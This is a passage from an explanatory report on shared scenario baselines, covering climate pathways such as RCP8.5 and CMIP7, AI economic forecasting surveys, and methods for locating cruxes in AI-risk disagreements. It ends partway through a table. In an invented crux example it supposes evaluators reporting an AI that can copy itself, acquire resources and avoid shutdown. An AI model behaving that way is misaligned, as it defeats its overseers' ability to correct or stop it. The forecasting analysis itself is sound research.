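Riahi, Clarke and colleagues give the exact thresholds for a newer database, the Scenario Compass, in *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*. For emissions and energy use in 2010, 2015 and 2025, the limit for most values is a 25% difference from the reference figure. For 2020, when the pandemic distorted demand, it is 40% for most values. A scenario fails if any value is outside its limit. It stays in the database with a label, but the website hides it unless the user asks for it.

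These checks remove many scenarios. Of the 1,538 that reported coal use for 2025, 966 were outside the permitted range, whereas only one of 1,583 failed the coal check for 2020. But the 2025 reference figure was an extrapolation, about 25% above the 2020 figure, so some scenarios may have failed because the reference was too high.

Riahi and colleagues also flag implausible scenarios but do not exclude them. More than 507 gigawatts of nuclear power in 2030 counts as a major concern, because plants take at least five years to plan and build. So does less than 2,683 gigawatts of solar power, because the world is already adding solar faster than that figure implies. Apart from limits on bioenergy, carbon storage and food, nearly all the checks cover the past or the next few years, so a scenario can pass them even if its economy in 2080 is implausible.

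### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The designers of RCP8.5 meant it as a high-end case. According to *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, the IPCC wanted a few pathways that spanned almost everything in the published literature, and modellers needed a low, a middle and a high case. The modellers wanted the greenhouse gas concentrations quickly, so the designers published those first and worked out later what sort of society could produce them. SSP5-8.5 replaced RCP8.5 in the next round of model runs.

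RCP8.5 contained no climate policy, and as Grant and colleagues note, researchers often treated "no policy" and "business as usual" as the same thing. Many studies therefore presented RCP8.5 as what would happen if the world carried on as before. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading. RealClimate agrees that people misused the scenarios. Consultants and banks treated them as predictions, and people planning for climate change often assumed one pathway was the most likely.

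A coastal town deciding how high to build a sea wall can use a run of RCP8.5 to test whether the wall would survive an extreme case. If the town's engineers treat the same run as the expected case, the wall may take money that would have saved more lives elsewhere.

The CMIP7 scenarios no longer include emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the old top level. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that such high emissions "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewables, the spread of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also found that many of the old low-emissions pathways required cuts in the 2020s that did not happen.

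### The CMIP7 scenarios

The new set has seven scenarios.

| Scenario | Path of emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as the designers find plausible, after governments roll back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | Like High until the second half of the century, then down to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
| Medium | What follows if policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then gradually down to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
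| Low | Low enough that warming is likely to stay below 2°C |
| Very Low | Low enough to end the century at 1.5°C, having exceeded it by as little as plausible |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts than in Very Low, so warming exceeds 1.5°C by more before carbon removal reverses it |

The design team wrote these descriptions, and seven modelling teams then turned them into numbers (ScenarioMIP, 2026). Several models produced a version of each scenario, and one version became the "marker" that climate centres run. For High, modellers found that SSP3 and SSP5 could lead to similar emissions. They chose SSP3 for the marker partly because its poorer, more divided world would find it harder to adapt, which makes the scenario more useful for studying impacts. High-to-Low uses SSP5 because only a rich and inventive society could plausibly cut emissions so fast after 2050.

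Van Vuuren and colleagues state that the High scenario is neither business as usual nor a no-policy baseline. It would require climate policy to collapse and renewable energy prices to stop falling, perhaps because materials for batteries and wind turbines ran short. The world would also have to burn more fossil fuel than all known reserves that are profitable to extract today, though less than the estimated total underground.

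The highest scenario is lower than before, but by less than talk of a retired scenario suggests. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect warming in 2100 to range from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C across the set. Those are central estimates, and *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a notice from the modellers' association, IAMC, adds that warming could still exceed 4°C because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. The High scenario also eventually reaches 8.5 watts per square metre, about 20 years later than RCP8.5.

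The set comes without probabilities. The designers say that methods for calculating them involve subjective choices on which researchers disagree. They expect people to consider the scenarios at the edges less likely than those in the middle, but warn that Medium is not a "most likely" scenario. A bank that needs one expected path will probably use Medium anyway. As with the UK government's AI scenarios, readers still supply their own probabilities when none are given, and these can be far wrong, as they were for RCP8.5.

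### Pielke's criticism and the climate scientists' reply

The political scientist Roger Pielke has criticised RCP8.5 for years. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, published soon after the new set, he wrote that CMIP had "finally" retired an extreme and outdated scenario that had dominated climate research and policy for over a decade. His larger complaint is about accountability. He could find no public rules for choosing the people who design the CMIP scenarios and no published declarations of their interests. Some of the same modellers produce scenarios for a network of more than 140 central banks and financial supervisors, and commercial banks have to test their finances against those scenarios. Pielke says he is not alleging wrongdoing.

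RealClimate answered that replacing the scenarios was routine. Each round of CMIP gets a new set because the old one starts too far in the past, and researchers had expected this one for years. RealClimate also defended the old high-end runs, arguing that strong forcing makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variation. The IPCC wanted to describe a world 3°C or 4°C warmer by averaging models as they passed those temperatures, and enough models reached them only under SSP5-8.5. Even under RCP8.5, no ice sheet model melted Greenland as fast as it is actually melting, so a forcing that is too strong might compensate for models that are not sensitive enough.

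These are good reasons to run an extreme case, however unlikely its emissions are. They don't justify using the same case to estimate the probable cost of climate change, because that estimate depends on how likely the emissions are. The ice sheet argument is weaker than the others because two errors that cancel out for Greenland today may not cancel out in 2080. A better ice model would be a safer remedy.

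Van Vuuren and colleagues cite a critique of the highest scenarios from 2017, during the previous round of work, which they date from 2015 to 2020. RealClimate is therefore not quite right that doubts arose only years after the last models had used these scenarios. By the time the previous round's climate results came out, five years of the projected period had already passed. RealClimate acknowledges that updates take far too long and says annual ones should be possible with enough funding. In *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data* (2025), Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, who help run CMIP, propose annual updates for the recent past and new projections every five years.

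The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both think that high-end runs have legitimate uses and that many people misused them. They disagree mainly about how much to blame the scenarios' designers. Users ignored the original purpose, but the designers went years without publishing a warning as plain as the one that now accompanies the High scenario.

### Who gets to design the scenarios

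Pielke found that 16 of the 29 people credited with the CMIP7 emissions dataset worked at IIASA or the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. Of the 64 people credited with the dataset or the design paper, 21 had co-written at least one of the founding papers of the RCPs or SSPs. Of the 36 institutions involved, one was in China, two were in India and two were in Africa.

Keeping some of the same people is useful because few know how to build these scenarios, but it also means that people often review their own old assumptions. The designers held webinars in 2023, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people, and opened later drafts to anyone, so Pielke is wrong that the public had no chance to comment. But people who comment on a draft do not decide what goes into it. RealClimate's reply also did not address his points about selection and declarations of interest.

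Funding explains much of the imbalance. Fujimori and colleagues, several of whom work at IIASA, report that EU research programmes paid for most of the recent intercomparison projects. A team normally has to belong to the funded consortium to take part, so a capable group in Brazil or China can miss out because nobody invited it.

This affects the content of the scenarios. Pielke cites a 2024 study by Tejal Kanitkar and colleagues of 556 scenarios from the IPCC's last assessment. In all of them, average income in regions with 60% of the world's people, mostly in Africa and Asia, was still below the world average in 2050. Some regions must be below average unless all are equally rich, but with more modellers from those regions, at least a few scenarios would probably have shown one of them catching up.

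Fujimori and colleagues propose an open platform. A central body would approve each project, anyone could comment on the draft protocol, and any team with a suitable model could submit results. They admit that this would take more staff time and slow the research. It would also do little for countries that have no modelling team, unless someone pays to train one.

### Why a collection of scenarios is not a probability distribution

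Nappo argues that the average and spread of a collection of scenarios have no meaning as probabilities. On this view, if most of the 1,700 scenarios in a database keep warming below a certain level, it is a mistake to conclude that the world probably will too.

The IPCC sets no limit on how many scenarios a team can submit, so one team can shift the median by submitting many. Suppose one model contributes eight scenarios that end at 2°C of warming, and two other models contribute one each that ends at 3°C. The median of the ten scenarios is 2°C, but if each model counts once, the median is 3°C. Counting each model once doesn't solve the problem, because many models share methods and assumptions, so two of them may provide little more evidence than one.

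Researchers also choose what to study, so a type of scenario can be common without being likely. About 90% of the scenarios in the IPCC's last assessment used SSP2, the middle storyline. Many teams presumably chose it because they found it the most plausible, but it was also convenient. Governments had asked how to meet the Paris Agreement's temperature goals, such as limiting warming to 1.5°C, so teams ran many scenarios that meet them.

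Failed runs also bias the database. In a world of regional rivalry, models often have no solution that keeps warming low, so researchers have no scenario to submit. The low-warming scenarios in the database therefore mostly describe worlds where limiting warming was manageable. The average cost of staying below 2°C across these scenarios leaves out the cases where the model had no solution.

A collection of scenarios can still support other conclusions. The IPCC reported that emissions peaked before 2025 in every scenario that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Nappo considers this informative because many teams had tried to find workable routes with later cuts. The finding still depends on what the models allow. The IPCC also wrote that emissions "are projected to peak" by then in such pathways, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a forecast that they would.

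Organisers can make a collection of scenarios more useful by planning it in advance. Nappo describes two studies that tried to separate the effects of the model, the temperature target and the storyline. The one that used the IPCC's unplanned collection had limited success. The one that used a planned set could identify which climate policies kept appearing when the storyline changed, which a government worried about regional rivalry needs to know. But planning does not turn the counts into probabilities. If six models each run five storylines, one of them regional rivalry, with three targets, then 18 of the 90 scenarios feature regional rivalry. That 20% share reflects the organisers' design, and estimating how likely such a world is still requires a separate forecast.

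## Shared AI baselines and how analysts are compared with them

AI researchers have no equivalent of a climate protocol, so two analysts can publish very different numbers because they are answering different questions. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* describes an extreme case. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has scenarios in which the economy grows by as much as 18% a year. But Acemoglu is estimating the effect of the AI adoption he considers realistic in the near term, and Korinek is modelling an economy that already has AGI. Both could be right about their own case, and measuring how far they disagree would require estimates from both under the same assumptions about AI.

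### The references now in use

| Reference | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* | Five combinations of six uncertainties, with no new UK policy | How likely each one is, and what the UK government does |
| *AI 2027* | A dated series of events involving one leading company, the United States and China | Whether the company slows down in late 2027 |
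| The Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios | What AI can do at the end of 2030 | How widely people use it, how governments respond, and everything after 2030 |

The Government Office for Science encourages departments to start from its scenarios and work out what each would mean for their own area. Two departments that plan for the Take-Off scenario can compare their plans because they assume the same future. If one plans for Take-Off and the other for Slow Burn, their plans may have little in common, even though both can say they used the shared baseline. The scenarios are in practice five separate baselines, so departments have to state which one each plan uses.

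People use *AI 2027* as an informal reference because it gives dates. Other forecasts can be described as slower than *AI 2027*, and its writers measure progress as a multiple of its pace. But it combines technology, business and politics in a single story, so a single figure for pace can't capture every disagreement with it. For example, an analyst may expect AI to take over coding on schedule but still think that China would fail to steal the model.

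The Forecasting Research Institute wrote its scenarios for surveys, and they differ only in what AI can do. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all the freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or even days. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people.

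### What economists and others expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used these scenarios to survey five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Most results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

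On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid scenario 14%. Every group considered rapid progress the least likely. Respondents then forecast the economy once based on their overall expectations (the unconditional forecast) and once for each scenario, assuming it had come true.

In every group, the median unconditional forecast for average US GDP growth over 2025–2029 was about 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. The economists were still more optimistic than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that the team collected. Those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%.

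The next table gives the median forecasts for the longer term. Growth is the annual average for 2045–2049, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Growth, unconditional | Growth after rapid progress | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress | Wealth held by the richest tenth in 2050 after rapid progress |
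|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 54.6% | 75% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 57.7% | 80% |

The economists' figures imply that an extra percentage point of annual growth under rapid AI progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their unconditional forecast. But no group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some researchers have discussed.

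The fall in participation is larger by historical standards. The economists expect participation, which was about 62% in early 2026, to drop by 7 points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million. They acknowledge that the difference is not a clean measure of AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

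The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study of the same title, gives the economists' reasons for expecting AI that outperforms people at most tasks to add only one percentage point to growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centres take years to build. An ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars could also cancel some of the gains. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030.

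The sample may not represent the experts the team wanted to survey. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, which had little effect on the results, but reweighting cannot correct for opinions they never observed. A superforecaster who took part raised this problem in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). Only 30 of about 2,200 invited AI industry staff completed the survey, and he suspects they were those who expected the least from AI, since the others would have been less willing to take time away from their work. This is a guess, but it would explain why the AI experts in the survey sound so much more cautious than the heads of AI companies.

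### No option for "none of these"

Respondents had to divide their probability among the three scenarios. When the institute published an earlier survey with much the same scenarios in November 2025, critics objected that it offered no suitable answer for someone who expected AI to stall. Even the slowest scenario included household robots and AI that could do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Calling this scenario "slow" could also make respondents think of it as the minimum.

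One of the researchers replied, in a personal capacity, that the question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" covers everything slower than its description and "rapid" covers everything faster. The researcher added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, that tired respondents give worse answers, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The researcher agreed that the published results should include the words "best matching".

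This reply shows that the question was coherent, but we still can't tell how much of the economists' 39% was for a stall and how much was for steady progress that falls just short of the moderate scenario. The complaint that the slow scenario is too ambitious is also only partly right. The Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate that by February 2026 leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. Success on METR's tasks does not guarantee success on real freelance jobs, but AI was at least close to the slow scenario's level for software before the survey closed, while household robots were not close to the level it described for them. Adding a fourth option for "less than slow" and asking about software and robots separately would have solved most of these problems, though the survey would have taken a few minutes longer.

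A second objection was that the institute had reported the earlier survey's answers as probabilities, when the survey had asked what share of an expert panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 30%. So would one who thinks there is a 30% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 70% chance that nobody will, although only this second forecaster believes that the panel might agree on rapid progress. The institute corrected its report to describe the answers as predicted shares of the panel.

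### Splitting a gap between two analysts

Shared scenarios make it possible to separate two reasons for a disagreement. Analysts may disagree about how likely each scenario is, or about what would happen within it. An analyst's overall growth forecast is:

overall growth = sum over scenarios of (probability × growth in that scenario)

The numbers below are invented.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall growth |
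|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: probability | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Analyst A: growth | 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.35% |
| Analyst B: probability | 10% | 50% | 40% | |
| Analyst B: growth | 2% | 3% | 7% | 4.50% |

The gap between A's and B's overall forecasts is 2.15 points. If A keeps her growth figures but adopts B's probabilities, her forecast rises by 0.50 points to 2.85%. If she keeps her probabilities but adopts B's growth figures, it rises by 0.55 points to 2.90%. These separate effects add up to 1.05 points. The other 1.10 points arise only because B both considers rapid progress more likely and expects more growth from it.

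To get a two-part split, the analysts can divide the joint part equally, which attributes 1.05 points to probabilities and 1.10 to growth. But they should also report the joint part separately, because it affects how much the gap would shrink if they agreed on only probabilities or only growth. The gap would fall to 0.55 points if B adopted A's probabilities, but only to 1.65 if A adopted B's.

The same method shows that the superforecaster behind Bayesian Investor differs from the economists mainly in what he expects to happen within the scenarios. He gave slow progress a 3% chance, moderate progress 48% and rapid progress 49%, and expected growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. The median economist expected growth of 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% in the three scenarios for 2045–2049. Weighting those growth rates by the economists' own average probabilities gives about 2.6%, and weighting them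 by his gives about 3.1%. The periods differ slightly, but adopting his view of AI progress up to 2030 would close only about half a point of the gap of more than 29 points between his growth forecast and the economists'.

### Do analysts disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into four parts:

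| Source of the spread | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist being very unsure, rather than from disagreement between them. Nearly all of their disagreement was about economic growth within a scenario. AI experts showed the same pattern: disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 14.3% of their variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for 0.5%.

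The last share is so small partly because the economists thought rapid progress would make little difference to growth by 2030. The published variances imply that their average forecasts with and without rapid progress were about one percentage point apart. An economist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance instead of 10% adds about 0.1 points to her growth forecast. If economists came to believe that rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same differences in probability would change their forecasts ten times as much.

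Karger and colleagues also combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so disagreement over which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about the economy. Economists did disagree about this, and the middle half of their probabilities for the slow scenario ranged from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so separating the two would probably shift only one or two percentage points of the variance, which is too little to change the conclusion for 2030.

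It is much less secure for 2050, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two respondents can accept the same rapid scenario but disagree about the next twenty years, with one assuming that AI stops improving and the other that it runs most companies by 2040. The calculation counts their difference as one about economics, although it is largely about AI. Bayesian Investor, for example, expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress, so the choice between those scenarios hardly affected his forecast for 2050. He also doubts that capability and adoption are separate questions over such a long period, since AI that can found and run companies would not have to wait for existing firms to adopt it.

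Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different capabilities under the same label, but they think this had little effect. In their written reasons, respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. This offers some reassurance about 2030, but it doesn't show what those respondents assumed about AI in 2045. A survey meant to isolate economic disagreement about 2050 would have to describe what AI can do by then.

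### What a usable baseline must specify

A shared baseline first needs milestones that two readers would judge the same way. The UK's Take-Off scenario defines its capability level by cognitive tasks, whereas the institute's rapid scenario also requires capable robots. An analyst who expects superb software and clumsy robots in 2030 would choose Take-Off from the UK set, but might reasonably choose either moderate or rapid progress in the survey. Comparing the two answers could then suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. A baseline should therefore state the task, success rate and cost for each milestone, and score cognitive and physical work separately.

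A shared baseline also needs a cut-off date for its data. In February 2026, a shorter version of the economics survey went to the institute's regular panel. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, though the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both. The panel consists of different people, so the higher figure may not reflect a change of mind. But the main survey had opened four months earlier, and answers from October and February went into the same average. A reader whose forecast differs from the published median can't tell how much of the difference comes from news that arrived in between.

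The baseline must also specify whose AI it describes. *AI 2027* follows the best model inside one company. In Take-Off, the public gets versions about six months behind the leading systems. The institute counts a capability as achieved once an AI system can do the task at the same cost as a human. These can be three different levels of AI at any one time. A police force worried about criminals using AI needs a baseline that describes what is available to the public, while someone forecasting automated research needs one that describes the AI inside the leading laboratory.

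Policy is the hardest thing to hold constant in a shared baseline. The UK scenarios hold only UK policy constant and include action by others, such as the safety standards in the Augmented Growth scenario. The institute told respondents that regulation could delay the use of AI and let each of them judge by how much. If one economist expects strict limits on automation and another expects none, their growth forecasts will differ even if they agree about everything else.

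In another part of the survey, Karger and colleagues held policy constant by asking for forecasts with none of six proposed policies in place. They then asked for the effect of adding each policy alone. The median economist thought that retraining support would add 0.1 points to growth by 2030, or 0.2 points if AI progress was rapid, and that a universal basic income would lower participation by 2 points. These effects are easier to compare than the main forecasts because everyone assumed the same policies were absent. People can also agree on the effects but disagree about which policies to support. The median economist expected a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but only 14% of economists supported one, compared with 57% of the public.

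### When laboratories pause

Events in 2026 showed that the AI Futures Project's condition of no major deliberate slowdown is unclear. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks over safety concerns. In September it announced a wider pause, to last until it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

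Two weeks is only 4% of a year, so the August pause was probably too short to count. An open-ended pause is harder to classify. If nobody defines "major" in advance, a forecaster whose milestone doesn't arrive can blame any pause, and a critic can dismiss every pause as trivial. A baseline could define a major slowdown as one in which the leading company, or all of its close rivals, cut frontier training by at least half for at least three months for safety or policy reasons. Other thresholds would work just as well if they were published before the event. The baseline also needs a rule for mixed motives, because a company short of chips may call its delay a safety measure.

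The assumption is also ambiguous in a second way. It can mean "suppose we later learn that nobody slowed AI development" or "suppose nobody could slow it". These give different answers if fast progress makes a slowdown more likely. Imagine 100 possible futures, half with fast AI progress and half with slow progress. Frightened governments and companies slow development in 60% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones. That leaves 20 fast futures and 45 slow ones without a slowdown, so under the first meaning the chance of fast progress is 20 out of 65, or 31%. It stays at 50% under the second meaning, which only removes the possibility of a slowdown from the model.

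Most timeline models make the second calculation, because they contain no brakes to begin with. It is the right one for a government that wants to know what would happen if it did nothing. A person planning a career or an investment needs an unconditional forecast, which requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is. Suppose an analyst gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely:

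0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

An analyst who publishes all three inputs can be compared with people who make either assumption. If a slowdown happens, the 10% forecast still applies and can be graded.

### A jointly maintained report

Around late 2022, the blogger Trevor Klee proposed an AI counterpart to the IPCC's climate reports. He complained that people kept building their own theories of when AGI would arrive from a few facts, and that even a correct prediction would get lost among counterarguments. He wanted a paid team to spend about six months building a common set of data and models with every assumption stated. When a new technique appeared, the team would adjust a model instead of starting another argument. The report would also cover AI's present effects and what people could do about them, because officials who heard a date for AGI would want to know what to do now.

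Klee would keep uncertainty about the data separate from uncertainty about the model. If one person gives AGI by 2043 a 60% chance and another gives it 90%, neither can tell whether better measurements would bring them closer or whether they have incompatible ideas of how AI progresses. He would also replace exact percentages with broad categories, such as "likely" for anything above 66%, because a 60% chance of AGI is less precise than a weather forecaster's 60% chance of rain. Categories would make the report easier to read but harder to grade, since a 67% forecast and a 95% forecast would both count as "likely". The team could publish both the categories and the percentages.

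Klee points out that the first IPCC report, in 1990, could not yet distinguish warming from natural variation, which answers an objection some would raise, that AI forecasting is too young for a similar report. A commenter on his post replied that the IPCC at least had a better-defined question. That is true, so an AI report would have to begin with definitions, which would be useful even if the team never agreed on a date.

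Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, should run a process for turning evidence into agreement. In his view, the International Scientific Report on AI, written by 96 experts and backed by 30 countries, gathers evidence well, but nobody has a process for reaching agreement on it. He notes that IPCC authors reach conclusions by discussion rather than voting and describe their remaining disagreements in standard terms. The United Nations has since formed a scientific panel on AI, though Bommasani considers its role unclear.

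The main danger is that forecasters will anchor on the report's published figures. Suppose two analysts expect growth of 2% and 8%, and the report's central figure is 3%. If each moves halfway towards it, they end up at 2.5% and 5.5%. Their disagreement has halved, although neither has learned anything about AI. Karger and colleagues suggest that something like this may have happened in their survey, which displayed past economic data prominently beside the questions. Bayesian Investor also thinks that respondents relied too heavily on familiar historical rates. Neither has shown that this happened, but the institute could easily test the idea by hiding the historical charts from a random half of respondents.

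This worry is a good reason not to publish an official date for AGI. It is a weaker objection to the rest of Klee's plan, because forecasters can share definitions, data and adjustable models without having to reach the same answer. These shared resources can still mislead, as the population assumptions in climate scenarios did, so the team should keep more than one model and let outsiders replace any input. It should also leave the grading to someone else, since the IPCC stopped commissioning scenarios after critics said it could not fairly assess its own. Contributors could submit their forecasts before seeing the report's figures and revise them afterwards. If the team published both versions, readers would know how much the forecasters had agreed beforehand.

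## Finding the questions on which analysts disagree

Two analysts can start from the same baseline and still publish dates decades apart. Part of the gap may disappear once they agree on what their words mean, so they should compare definitions before looking for a deeper cause.

### Disagreements about words

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task. The time needed to deploy such machines is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question about a single milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Both medians had also moved earlier in one year, from 2164 to 2116 for full automation and from 2060 to 2047 for outperforming humans.

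In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey of November 2025, experts mostly forecast specific outcomes for 2030 and 2040. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Individual experts differed far more. The most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. They all answered the same precise question, so loose definitions can't explain that gap.

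Definitions of AGI matter a great deal, and Sarma and colleagues list eight in common use. Some compare AI with a typical worker and others with the best expert, and one requires AI to transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also use the same term, "high-level machine intelligence", in one place for machines that outperform humans at every task and in another for AI that does most jobs as well as a typical person. The second could come years before the first.

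They suggest separating three stages: an AI with the capability exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. To compare their forecasts, they can put them on one definition:

1. Write out each milestone in full, including the tasks, the people whose work sets the standard, the cost, and which of the three stages it describes.
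2. Check that both dates are medians and that both forecasters make the same assumption about a deliberate slowdown.
3. Pick one of the milestones and ask each forecaster for the delay between it and the other one. Each should use their own estimate, because they may disagree mainly about the delay.
4. Convert both forecasts, then repeat the comparison at the other milestone.

Suppose the computer scientist expects AGI to take 4 years to affect jobs on a large scale, and the economist expects it to take 12.

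| | AGI exists | Major effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | 2030 | 2034 |
| Economist | 2033 | 2045 |
| Gap | 3 years | 11 years |

The original 15-year gap was between forecasts of two different events. Under a shared definition, the two forecasters are close on when AGI will exist but far apart on how fast it will spread, so they should spend their time on the second question. The converted dates are rough because medians don't add exactly, and forecasters who have full probability distributions should combine those instead.

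### How to measure a crux

Once the definitions match, the analysts can look for cruxes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used two measures of how good a crux is, both of them averages over the possible answers to a question. The value of information is how much the answer would change one person's forecast, and the value of discrimination is how much it would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. They calculated both on a logarithmic scale because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

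Ana and Ben are invented forecasters who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. They consider whether evaluators will report by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

| | Chance of such a report | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |

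The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by the chance of each answer. For Ben:

0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

Ana's forecast will move by 10 points whether the answer is yes or no. Ben's will move by 9 points if the answer is yes and by 1 if it is no, or 1.8 on average. But Ben also has less to learn. If they found out for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, Ana's forecast would move by 32 points on average and Ben's by only 3.9. The question therefore produces 31% of the maximum average movement for Ana and 46% for Ben. Rosenberg and colleagues report a similar percentage so that they can compare people who start from very different forecasts.

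The gap between Ana and Ben is now 18 points. It would widen to 19 if the answer were yes and shrink to 9 if it were no:

Ana expects 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 9 = 14 points

Ben expects 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 9 = 10 points

Averaging their two views, the question would reduce the gap from 18 points to 12, or by a third.

It does this only because they disagree about how likely the report is. Suppose Ben also gave it a 50% chance and put catastrophe at 3% if yes and 1% if no. His overall forecast would still be 2%, but the gap would become either 27 points or 9, which averages 18, the same as today. For any question, each person's possible future forecasts must average out to the present one, so two people who agree on the chances of each answer can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average. They need a question on which their near-term predictions differ.

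Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal case. Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By the end of 2030, they would know whether the growth had happened and would almost agree about extinction.

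### An experiment with 22 people

The institute hoped to find such questions among real forecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Some readers blamed shallow engagement, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023.

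The study recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the concerned group. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31. Every two weeks, members of opposite groups met in pairs by video, summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes.

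The calls and an online forum produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions and developed four in more depth. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 questions. They estimated the chance of each event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened, and the organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not. "Catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

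The table gives group medians for four of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
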